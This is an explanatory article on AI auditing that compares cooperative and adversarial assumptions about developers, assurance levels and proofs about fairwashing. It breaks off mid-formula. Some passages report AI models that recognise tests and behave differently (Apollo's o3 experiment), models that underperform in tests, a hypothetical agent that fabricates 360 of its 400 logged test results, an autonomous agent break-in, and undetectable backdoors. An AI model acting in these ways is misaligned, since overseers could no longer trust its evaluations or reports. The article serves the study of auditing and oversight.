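# Cooperative and Adversarial Developer Assumptions in AI Model Audits

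## What an AI audit is and what it assumes about the developer

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, to tell others whether the company's claims hold and whether its systems and practices meet the standards that apply to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) distinguishes two activities within an audit: verification confirms or refutes a particular claim, and evaluation measures the properties of a model, system or organisation. Audits are needed because the companies that build the most capable models keep the details of training, testing and safeguards largely to themselves, partly for good reasons such as protecting trade secrets, protecting users' privacy and not showing criminals how a safeguard works. Outsiders must therefore take the company's word or rely on someone the company has given access.

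Suppose a developer states that its newest model cannot help an untrained person attack the control system of a water plant. The developer holds nearly all the evidence about the model. An auditor examines some of that evidence and publishes an assurance statement, which gives a conclusion, the level of confidence claimed, and the grounds for it. The statement's readers may be customers, insurers, investors or regulators, and they usually cannot repeat the work. It also matters who hired the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire, and calls the hired ones "external". Other writers use "third-party" for both, so readers cannot tell from the label alone who paid for the audit.

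An audit can examine a model (the trained network alone), a deployed system (the model with its instructions, filters and tools) or a company's practices, such as how it decides on a release. A finding about one does not carry over to another. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still do harm inside a program that lets it chain many tool calls, and a model with alarming abilities may be fairly safe behind strong controls. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for wrongly applying a finding about one to another, and they want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware. Up to the end of 2025, most outside assessments had concentrated on models.

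### Origins

AI auditing in its present form owes much to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By the time it appeared, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders often could not check whether the organisations followed them. The paper centres on verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. It uses "trust" to mean confidence in another party's claims based on such evidence. It recommended research into third-party auditing as a remedy for companies' weak incentives to report accurately on themselves, because an auditor can see confidential material under safeguards and report on it without publishing it. The paper left open who should pay for audits and acknowledged that there were not yet settled techniques for auditing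 AI systems.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) objected that lawmakers were mostly writing rules for internal audits, which companies commission, pay for and control. They compared audit regimes in finance, health, transport and other fields and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information, while outside examiners of AI struggled to get any. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) focused on access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As far as the public knew, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had consisted mainly of sending queries and reading answers. They noted that a developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They concluded that auditors need to see inside the model, and that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless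 they know what access the auditor had.

### Access, and what stays in the developer's hands

With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the weights (the numbers set by training) and the internal activity they produce, and lets the auditor train the model further. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. To check the water-plant claim, the auditor can use queries to pose the dangerous task, a little extra training to find out whether the ability was only dormant, and the internal test results to learn what the developer already knew.

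More access does not always give an auditor better evidence. Cen and Alur hold that every audit needs at least query access, because an auditor can attribute the answer to a query definitively to the system, whereas evidence obtained in other ways is less conclusive. They concede that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions. Their argument also assumes that the developer let the query reach the model in question and returned the answer unaltered, which is a safe assumption under ordinary conditions.

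The developer normally decides which model the auditor sees and with what settings, which records to hand over, which staff may talk to the auditor, and how long the audit lasts. These terms were tight in the investigation that followed a break-in by OpenAI's autonomous agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. These restrictions are not evidence of deceit, but they gave OpenAI some control over which mistakes the investigators could find.

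### Error, selection and lies

The developer holds so much of the evidence that every audit has to assume something about how the developer will use that position. Under the cooperative-developer assumption, the developer may make mistakes, be careless or know too little, but does not try to deceive the auditor. Under the adversarial-developer assumption, it may lie, hide systems or alter evidence if that would secure a favourable finding. A selective developer falls between the two, saying nothing false but choosing what the auditor sees. These assumptions are for designing an audit, and adopting the adversarial one does not accuse the developer of dishonesty, just as a shop may count a cashier's till without suspecting the cashier of theft.

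The water-plant statement is a company representation, which is a formal statement of fact by the developer that the auditor relies on without verifying. Suppose readers wrongly conclude that the model is harmless in this respect.

The developer's statement may be an honest error that everyone at the company believes. Perhaps its testers asked the model plain questions, got muddled answers and stopped, or a fault in the scoring program marked successes as failures. An auditor can expose the error by reading the raw transcripts and repeating the tests with different questions and more persistence. A cooperative developer will help because it would rather know about the error. Even so, an audit can miss it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a few weeks of queries can fail to reveal abilities that only skilled prompting brings out.

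A developer can also mislead an auditor with genuine evidence by selecting what to supply. Suppose the developer has five versions of the model, and the public one fails the task while a version with fewer filters, built for one large customer, completes it. The developer hands over the public version with its genuine test results and carefully writes, truthfully, that "the model supplied cannot help". The auditor and the reader then wrongly conclude that the developer's models in general cannot help, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. Further testing of the public version, however expert, would not correct this mistake. The auditor needs a full list of versions, a random sample of logs and interviews with staff the auditor chooses. Compute accounting, a record of where the company's computing power went, also helps because an undeclared training run can appear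 in it as unexplained use. Selection can also be unintentional, since an audit can drift towards whatever is best documented.

If the statement is a lie, staff know that the model succeeds. They delete the transcripts, or send the auditor's queries to a weaker model. The evidence that would have exposed selection is now itself in doubt, because a list can omit a version and an employee can edit a log. The auditor needs evidence that the developer could not have altered, or that reaches the auditor by another route: a whistleblower's disclosure, an inspection without notice, or hardware attestation, which is a signed report from a chip stating which code and model ran on it. (A company's written attestation, despite the name, is only another representation.)

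Goyal and colleagues simulated one such trick. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and had an imagined developer answer some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. A second network acted as the auditor and tried to identify the substituted responses. Its success depended mainly on access to the classifier's internals, and the early layers helped most. When the auditor instead had to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to internals. This supports the idea that detecting manipulation takes a different kind of evidence from measuring a property. It supports claims about large language models less strongly, because the classifiers were tiny and a developer prepared to substitute answers might also try to substitute the internal readings.

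Financial auditors have long distinguished error from fraud, and Brundage and colleagues build this distinction into their four proposed grades of audit. Only the top two aim to address deliberate deception. They also borrow the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, typically that there has been no fraud, and the more limited job auditors take on.

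### Deceptive models and deceptive companies

A statement can also be false because the model behaves differently when tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. In the water-plant case, the developer may have tested carefully and reported honestly, while the model picked up signs of a test and performed below its ability. The false statement would then be an error on the company's part rather than a deception.

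Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this effect by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Removing passages in which the model speculated about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Written reasoning does not reveal every case of evaluation awareness. An analysis of internal activity in Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need white-box access. It has an interest in that conclusion because it conducts such evaluations, but the o3 experiment does require the ability to edit a model's reasoning, which ordinary query access does not provide.

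Test-aware models and deceptive companies require different remedies, though people often confuse the two problems, perhaps because both are called "deception". When a model is test-aware, the developer is the auditor's best source of help because it can supply the reasoning text, the internal activity and the means to suppress the model's recognition of a test. When the company is deceptive, those same tools come from the party under suspicion, and white-box access to a substitute model proves nothing about the model on sale. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat lying by a model and manipulation by a developer as separate audit tasks. In their tests on four large language models, the first level of access to the hidden layers provided most of the benefit for detecting lies, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the detector's training.

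If a developer knows that its model performs below its ability in tests and doesn't say so, the auditor has to establish both what the model can do and what the company knew. Internal messages and interviews can provide evidence of the company's knowledge that measurements of the model cannot.

### Honest companies with false records

A developer can also mislead its auditor unknowingly. Suppose it left the water-plant tests to an AI agent, which ran only 40 attempts but logged 400 failures, inventing the rest. The developer believes the log and passes it on. Interviews with staff would not reveal the fabrication, because they believe the log too. Comparing the log with a record the agent could not write to, such as the server's count of queries, would reveal it.

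Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, offer a way to think about such records. They grade evidence from 0 to 3 by asking who could have altered it without detection:

- At 0 stands the agent's own account of what it did.
- At 1 stand logs under the control of the company that provides the agent, which the agent cannot alter but the company can.
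- At 2 stand records that a cryptographic commitment, witnessed by an outsider, has fixed in place, so that later tampering shows.
- At 3 stand records produced inside attested hardware, which also guards against fabrication before the commitment.

On this scale, an auditor with full white-box access to unattested records is still at grade 1, because full access does not rule out forgery.

A record that can't be forged can still mislead. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification services that checked its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 because the reading might have been partial, and 74 of those had stopped at exactly the reading limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A signature on such a record is valid but covers only the beginning of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every record that an audit relies on to state whether the observation finished, what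 population it came from, and what was left out and why. Otherwise, a developer could present records selectively and still have a valid signature on each one. For example, an authentic log of chat tests contains nothing about what the same model does when it has tools.

### Residual trust

Residual trust is what the auditor must still believe without checking for the audit's conclusion to hold. In a cooperative audit of the water-plant claim, it would include the beliefs that the model supplied is the model on sale, that the logs are complete and that the staff spoke frankly. An audit built for an adversarial developer can remove these assumptions one at a time, but it adds others. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a design that treats the audited party as untrusted and uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing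 the data behind it. The auditor still relies on the soundness of the cryptography and on the mechanism that ties the proof to the actual software, and assumes that the host machine has not tampered with its own programs. Ghanem and Al-Bander likewise assume that the hardware's root of trust and the outside witness are sound. If such methods were used on the water-plant developer, the auditor would have to trust a chip maker and whoever confirmed that the right model was loaded, instead of the company's test team.

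## What an audit can conclude at each level of trust

Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits by how much the auditor takes on the developer's word, using four AI Assurance Levels that run from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). A level expresses how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, favourable or not, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor. Some of the terms come from other industries, where reviewers already offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. "Very high assurance" has no settled meaning in the auditing literature, and Brundage and colleagues took the standard for AAL-4 from the verification of arms control treaties.

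The table below paraphrases their description of each level. The costs are loose estimates, which they give "with very high uncertainty".

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually a few weeks | Months | Several years, without a break | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of one system; a little non-public information | Gray-box access to one or more systems; the company's safety cases; evidence about wider practices | White-box access to all models; detailed logs and compute accounts; all relevant staff and safety-related messages | Training data, weights and deployment settings; facilities and staff at short notice |
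| Methods | Standard capability tests; comparing documents with stated policies | Repeating the company's tests; confirming that the model examined is the one deployed; some continuous monitoring | Automated monitoring for changed behaviour and undeclared training; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Hardware attestation; destructive tests of hardware; unannounced inspections; whistleblower bounties; attacks on the verification tools |
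| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing through an API gave no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure for this deployment | Compute accounts confirm that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Hardware attestation and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to an agreed compute cap, even allowing for evasion |
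| Cannot detect | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several colluding parties | Entirely new evasion techniques; a compromised hardware supply chain; unknown flaws in the cryptography |
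| Assumption about the company | Its representations are largely true | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | It may conceal things, but the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | It may be cheating with great determination and ample resources |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
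| Readiness | Some recent assessments already qualify | A near-term goal | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if large investments begin soon | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 on the same condition |

### Where the assumption changes

At AAL-1, the water-plant developer gives the auditor query access to several versions of one system and a few internal documents about it. The auditor would notice if the model produced working attack code under standard tests, or if the documents plainly contradicted the company's stated policy. For everything else, the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements, including its statement that the tested system is the one customers use. The example conclusion is therefore only that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence of an ability, which is much weaker than concluding that the ability is absent. Some standards in other fields would not count such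 an engagement as an audit. Brundage and colleagues include it because it still gives readers more information than a company's assessment of itself.

An AAL-2 auditor uses the company's documents to decide where to look, but bases the conclusion on direct evidence. The auditor confirms that the audited model is the deployed one and checks most or all of the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. These checks are enough to expose negligence and the reporting of only favourable test results. They do not cover everything a selective developer might do, because the auditor examines samples and assumes that they represent the rest. For example, the auditor could find out that the water-plant developer had thrown away bad results for its public model, but could easily miss the version built for one large customer if nobody mentioned it.

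The example conclusion for AAL-2 has another weakness. An auditor who reproduces the company's own tests confirms that the company reported the results correctly, but if the tests were too easy, repeating them gives the same misleading results.

AAL-3 reverses the default, so every company activity is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and the auditor may examine any system, process or decision. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards already provide. With these powers, an auditor should catch most concealment, including material misrepresentations and large undisclosed training runs.

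AAL-3 still fails against a company that can corrupt the monitoring. The example conclusion also covers only training runs above an agreed size, but small actions can matter a great deal. Brundage and colleagues mention switching off a safety feature and carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. A short extra training run that removed the water-plant model's refusals might also fall below the threshold and leave the auditor's statement literally true.

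At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat. Separate teams with no shared dependencies verify the same facts, and some of them attack the verification tools to find out whether a company could defeat the tools. Governments would probably have to take part, for enforcement and because some of the evidence would touch on national security. Brundage and colleagues think such audits may eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety, in which neither side could safely take the other's word. Even at this level, the auditor can claim to detect deception only as far as the verification infrastructure allows.

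Auditors with more access must meet stricter requirements. A single small team with ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures may carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and requires that no one company provide most of an auditor's income. At AAL-3, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. These rules matter for residual trust because public readers of a high-level audit see very little of the secret evidence and have to rely on the auditor's judgement of it.

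The next table sorts the claims by what the auditor assumes about the developer. The claims about the water-plant model are invented illustrations.

| Assumption about the developer | Level required | What the auditor could claim | What could still make the claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | AAL-2, or AAL-1 for a narrower claim | "We tested the model now on sale, and it did not complete the task." | Weak tests; a mistake outside the sampled areas |
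| Selective | AAL-2 for selected test results; AAL-3 for unmentioned versions | "None of the company's models completed the task, including those built for single customers." | Falsified logs or compromised monitoring |
| Adversarial | AAL-3 against most concealment; AAL-4 against a determined cheat | "We examined every model above the agreed size, and the evidence would hold even if the company had tried to hide one." | A new evasion technique; compromised chips; a model below the agreed size |

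### Recommended levels and readiness

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A company might count as leading, for example, if within the past year it had produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. They decline to prescribe more than that. Both recommended levels assume a cooperative developer, so even if every company followed the recommendations, none of the resulting audits would aim to expose a deliberate lie.

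The reason is partly cost and partly that the tools are not ready. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that the auditor has to establish that nothing important is missing, which is much harder than analysing what the company has supplied. Another is that the information an auditor most wants is often what the company most needs to protect. The conclusion also has to stay true after the inspection, even though a company can change a filter or a system's instructions in moments.

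Brundage and colleagues describe both simple and technical remedies for each obstacle. To protect its secrets, a company can vet auditors and divide the secrets among them, or it can use zero-knowledge proofs. Bounties can encourage staff to report a hidden training run, and compute accounting can help reveal one. To keep a conclusion current, auditors can work permanently inside the company, as examiners do at large American banks, or monitoring devices can send out a small, pre-agreed stream of information. The simple remedies are available now, although Brundage and colleagues doubt that all of them would work at scale.

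In 2026, most audits were at the bottom of the scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations still consisted of testing versions of a model through an API, and describes two exceptions. In March, one employee of METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The other exception was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The heads of both companies have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's.

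Charnock and colleagues object that earlier papers recommending on-site reviews, including the one that proposed the AALs, did not explain what such a review would involve. They propose continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do comparable work, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request. This would meet some of AAL-3's requirements. But one person's three-week review falls far short of several years of white-box access to every model, and early 2027 now looks optimistic for AAL-3.

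### What a pass is worth: an example with invented numbers

The assumption about the developer changes how much a reader should learn from a favourable audit. Suppose that 10% of models are unsafe before anyone audits them, and that safe models always pass. The audit catches 90% of unconcealed faults, but only 20% of faults that the developer has concealed. These figures are invented for illustration.

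Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and pass the audit, and 100 are unsafe. If no developer of an unsafe model conceals the fault, the audit misses 10 of the unsafe models. If 30% of those developers conceal it, the audit misses 31, including 24 of the 30 with concealed faults and 7 of the other 70. If they all conceal it, the audit misses 80.

| Unsafe models whose developer conceals the fault | Unsafe models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
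|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| 30% | 31 | 931 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |

If *c* is the share of unsafe models with a concealed fault, the audit misses a fraction *m* = 0.1 + 0.7*c* of the unsafe models. The chance that a passing model is unsafe is 0.1*m* ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*m*).

The certificate is identical in all three cases. A reader who assumes that nobody conceals faults will put the risk at 1.1%. In the worst case, where everyone with a fault conceals it, the risk is 8.2%, about seven times as high and only slightly below the 10% risk before the audit.

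In the same example, with 30% concealment, the risk after a pass is 3.3%. Catching every ordinary fault would lower it to 2.6%, while catching half the concealed faults, with ordinary testing unchanged, would lower it to 2.4%. More thorough testing of the usual kind therefore can't bring the risk below 2.6%, and reducing it further requires the kinds of evidence that AAL-3 and AAL-4 add.

A real auditor would not know most of these numbers. The auditor could estimate the 90% by planting ordinary faults in a model and looking for them, but this would not reveal the 20% or the share of developers who conceal. That share might also depend on the audit. A strict audit could discourage concealment by making it likely to fail, and a company with something to hide might choose to buy an AAL-1 audit if it is allowed to choose.

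### Whether one scale is enough

From AAL-1 to AAL-4, auditors look deeper, cover more of the company, and gather evidence that would better withstand deception. Real audits don't always follow this pattern. METR's review at Anthropic lasted about as long as an AAL-1 audit and covered only part of one safeguard, but it included access to internal systems that an AAL-1 auditor would never see, so no single level describes it well.

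A pilot in the summer of 2026 departed from the scale in a different way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a protected machine that hid the test questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers. Brundage, who cofounded the institute, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank working to make third-party audits effective and universal. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot relied on hardware attestation, which belongs to AAL-4, but it covered one small model on a single chip. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The pilot is better described as a trial of one component than as a working design for the four-level framework, which is how MINT Research presents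 it, because strong protection for one set of test questions is not evidence about the company's other models.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade such audits separately on what the auditor examines, how much the auditor sees, who controls the auditor, whether the auditor and the audited system share technical components, and who could have altered the evidence. They grade the last three from 0 to 3 and take the lowest as the overall grade for independence, but they publish all three beside it. An auditor whom the developer hires and pays gets at most 2 for control, however good the evidence. Separate grades let a reader see whether the audit is limited because the auditor saw too few systems or because the auditor saw enough of them but could not authenticate the records, which a single level such as "AAL-2" does not show.

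Their grade for shared components is also relevant to the AAL-3 assumption that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Adding auditors makes this more likely only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling, in which *n* auditors whose failures have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Failures could easily be correlated if several audit teams handed their work to AI agents built on the same model. METR's investigators at OpenAI had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

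AAL-4 requires teams with no shared dependencies, which is a sensible response but may not be sufficient. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Some problems are hard for everyone, even teams that work independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations assume correlations rather than measure them in real audits, so they show how the risk works but not how large it is.

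Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, treat scope, staffing, frequency and access to information as four separate choices. They expect findings about a model to lose their value quickly as people discover new ways around its safeguards, and findings about who may approve a release to last much longer. They also expect governance audits to be cheaper and to disrupt development less. They wrote about internal auditors, before the AALs appeared, but the same difference affects outside audits. If one certificate covers both a model and the company's decision-making, part of the certificate may go out of date long before the rest. Brundage and colleagues accept this and want auditors to check each element as often as it changes, with certificates that lapse automatically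 after an important change.

*Frontier AI Auditing* makes a good argument for keeping one scale. Its levels concern the risk from the company as a whole, and an auditor who knows one model in depth may know very little about that. A deep audit with a narrow scope should not earn a high level, because readers would then make the abstraction error that the scale is supposed to prevent. An insurer or a government buyer can also put "AAL-2" into a contract more easily than five separate grades. The scale therefore works well as a set of minimum requirements, where an audit must meet every condition of a level to claim it. But it poorly describes audits that meet only some of the conditions, and for these the auditor would do better to publish the components as well.

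Even then, audits would not assess how well the people involved understand their own systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which still sets out the four levels in their original form, argues that no existing proposal does. An AAL-3 auditor can interview all relevant staff, but if AI systems did much of the research, the staff may not understand it well enough to answer correctly.

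### Evidence for what each level can detect

Brundage and colleagues predict what auditors can detect at each level by reasoning from the access and methods involved and from experience in finance, aviation, nuclear power and arms control. They report no detection rates and no trial in which auditors at different levels looked for the same known faults. They call the levels preliminary sketches and ask others to specify them more rigorously. They also want further research, including pilots of AAL-3 and AAL-4 and tests in which independent teams try to forge attestations, evade monitoring and build hidden systems.

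There is some direct evidence that deeper access helps outside auditors find a company's honest mistakes. METR's reviewer at Anthropic found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is not evidence that such access would also expose deception, because Anthropic had invited the reviewer and had no apparent reason to hide those flaws.

For deception, the closest measurements come from Goyal and colleagues, who varied three resources in their simulated audits: access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the neural network that acted as auditor. They trained the auditing network under each combination and plotted which combinations performed equally well. Where a combination with little access matched one with a lot, an auditor could make up for missing access with more queries or more computing power. These were less able to replace access when the auditor had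 to detect answers the developer had substituted, because detection depended mainly on access to the early layers.

That result gives some support for placing white-box access at AAL-3, the first level that aims at deception, because gray-box access would not normally include those layers. It fits less well with the idea that every increase in access makes an audit more reliable. When Goyal and colleagues tested for unfamiliar kinds of lie, a larger auditing network kept improving the results, but deeper access did not always help. A company that could not give an auditor more access might therefore offer more computing power instead, and for some tasks the auditor would lose little by accepting.

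These experiments cover only a small part of what the AALs require. Goyal and colleagues note that a better-designed auditing network might do better with the same resources, so their results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. They did not vary access to documents or logs, although they suggest that others could extend the method to both. AAL-2 and AAL-3 mostly add evidence of this kind, such as internal messages, interviews, compute accounts and records of decisions. No one has measured how often such evidence would expose a company that had prepared for the audit, and the tools for a full trial of AAL-4 do not yet exist.

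## Mathematical limits and cryptographic remedies

Researchers have proved several results about auditing a company that may be trying to cheat, but nearly all concern a narrower task than checking the water-plant claim. The auditor tests whether a classifier, here a model that gives a yes-or-no answer about each person, treats two groups alike. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, the share of one group that gets a favourable answer minus the share of the other. If a lending model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Fairness is well suited to proofs because an auditor can measure it by counting answers. Some laws already require companies to have it audited.

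### What a single channel can certify

An auditor who sees the lender's model only through an interface the lender set up for the audit can certify that interface but not the product behind it. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proved this.

The proof considers two cases for any list of queries. If no set of answers would pass the test, the test is useless because it fails every company, honest or not. If some set would pass, a company that knows the queries and the measure can return those answers whatever its product does, and the auditor has nothing to compare them with. Adding more queries does not help, because all the answers arrive through the same channel.

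The result holds only when the auditor sees nothing but answers, has no independent knowledge of how the product behaves, and faces a company that knows what the auditor will calculate. It also applies only to favourable findings. The auditor still learns something if the interface fails the test, because a company has no obvious reason to fake a failure.

### Changes after the audit

A company could also answer every query truthfully and then replace the model. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies how much an audit restricts the replacement. In the paper's set-up, the company tells the auditor beforehand what type of model it uses, such as decision trees. The replacement must be of the same type and give the same answers to the audited queries, since the auditor could ask them again, but it may answer any other query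 differently.

They proved that if this type of model can produce any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the queries beats picking people at random, provided the random sample covers the same share of each group. With such a flexible model, the answer about one applicant doesn't constrain the answer about the next, so only the number of people covered matters. If the audit covers a share *a* of one group and *b* of the other, the gap could still lie anywhere in a range of width 2 − (*a* + *b*). Before any audit the width is 2, because the gap can run from −1 to 1. Covering 10% of each group reduces it to 1.8, and covering half of each group reduces it to 1.

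Real models are rarely that flexible, but Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can fit any audit sample up to a certain size and still be accurate about everyone else, as many large modern models can. The original proof also covers an auditor who does not know what type of model the company uses, since that auditor has to allow for every type.

They then tested four types of model, in 500 configurations, on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 records. They measured a model's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, and found that models with more capacity left more room for later change. On the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted best left almost no room for change, so an honest company that chose the most accurate model would be easy to audit. In most cases, though, the configuration that was hardest to audit lost less than 1% in accuracy. An auditor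 therefore can't count on commercial pressure to keep a dishonest company's model simple.

In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much a company can still widen the gap when the auditor can make only *B* queries. Let *N* be the number of people in the dataset whose answers would widen the gap if changed, and let *s* be the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses the queries, a company with unlimited model capacity can widen the gap by at least (*N* − *B*) ÷ *s*, or by zero if *B* is larger than *N*. The bound is exact when the two groups are the same size.

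Suppose a model approves half the applicants in each of two groups of 1,000, so that the gap is zero. *N* is then 1,000, the sum of the 500 rejected applicants in one group and the 500 approved applicants in the other. If an auditor makes 400 queries, a gap of 0.6 remains possible. Ruling out any gap would take 1,000 queries, enough for half of all the applicants.

Auditors usually also want their sample to accurately represent the model they are certifying, which leaves the company more room for change. A representative sample uses queries on people whose answers the company would not want to change. If the auditor in the example must divide the 400 queries equally between the groups and reproduce the model's gap to within 0.05, the room for change rises from 0.6 to 0.79.

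When Verma and colleagues tried two ordinary models, logistic regression and a small neural network, the changes they could achieve were consistently much smaller than these bounds allow. On a dataset of criminal-justice records, a little over 50 queries left logistic regression with very little room to change. Their analysis covers a single audit and leaves repeated audits and monitoring after release to future work. An auditor who could confirm at any time that the audited model was still in use would not have this problem.

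*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can in some cases hide a flaw in it that no practical test will find, even one with full access to the model.

### A second source of data

The remedy for relying on a single channel is to get evidence through another. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a method in which the auditor queries the model through the audit interface and separately collects answers that ordinary users receive from the product. The auditor then matches the two sets and counts the mismatches. If every item in one set has an exact counterpart in the other, a single mismatch shows that the interface does not reflect the product.

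Queries to the audit interface and the public site usually can't be matched exactly. The audit interface of a recruitment tool might include a field for gender, while the public site accepts only CVs, so the auditor has to infer gender from first names. The rule tested for this was right about 94.2% of the time, so even an honest company would seem inconsistent in about 5.8% of comparisons, or about seven out of 127. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of a false accusation should therefore flag the company only if there are more than 12 mismatches.

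A simulation tested this with a simple model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Women received favourable predictions at 0.24 times the rate of men, far below the 0.8 minimum in a common American rule on employment discrimination. The simulated audit interface returned altered answers, and once the alteration rate reached 32%, an auditor with no second source judged the model fair. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries to compare the interface's answers with a second source detected the alteration 70% of the time. About 340 comparisons raised the detection rate to 100% but left fewer queries for measuring fairness, which made the estimate of the gap less precise.

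These figures need caution because the published formulas do not reproduce them. The detection formula gives a probability close to 100% for the same inputs, not 70%. The formula for the lowest rate of alteration that would pass gives a negative number under the 0.8 rule, so the 32% must come from the simulation. Neither problem affects the basic method of counting mismatches, but the second undermines a further formula meant to tell regulators how many comparisons guarantee detection.

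The method requires the auditor to get the expected rate of honest mismatches from a source outside the company's control, such as a census. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if the company supplies or influences this figure, no number of comparisons will make the test reliable. The company must also be unable to distinguish the auditor from other users of the product. The auditor therefore relies on the second source and the estimate of its errors instead of on the audit interface.

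A mismatch does not show why the two sources differ. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public app, which faults could explain as well as deceit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore judge separately whether the model is unfair and whether the interface is faithful, because the law may need to respond differently to each problem.

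An auditor can easily find a second source for the model that the water-plant developer sells publicly. For the version built for one large customer, the auditor would need that customer's help. A model used only inside the developer's company may have no outside users who could serve as a second source.

### Control queries

An auditor can also mix in some queries whose true answers are already known. If the company alters answers, it may alter one of these control queries and give itself away. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give the probability of catching at least one altered control query as

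1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

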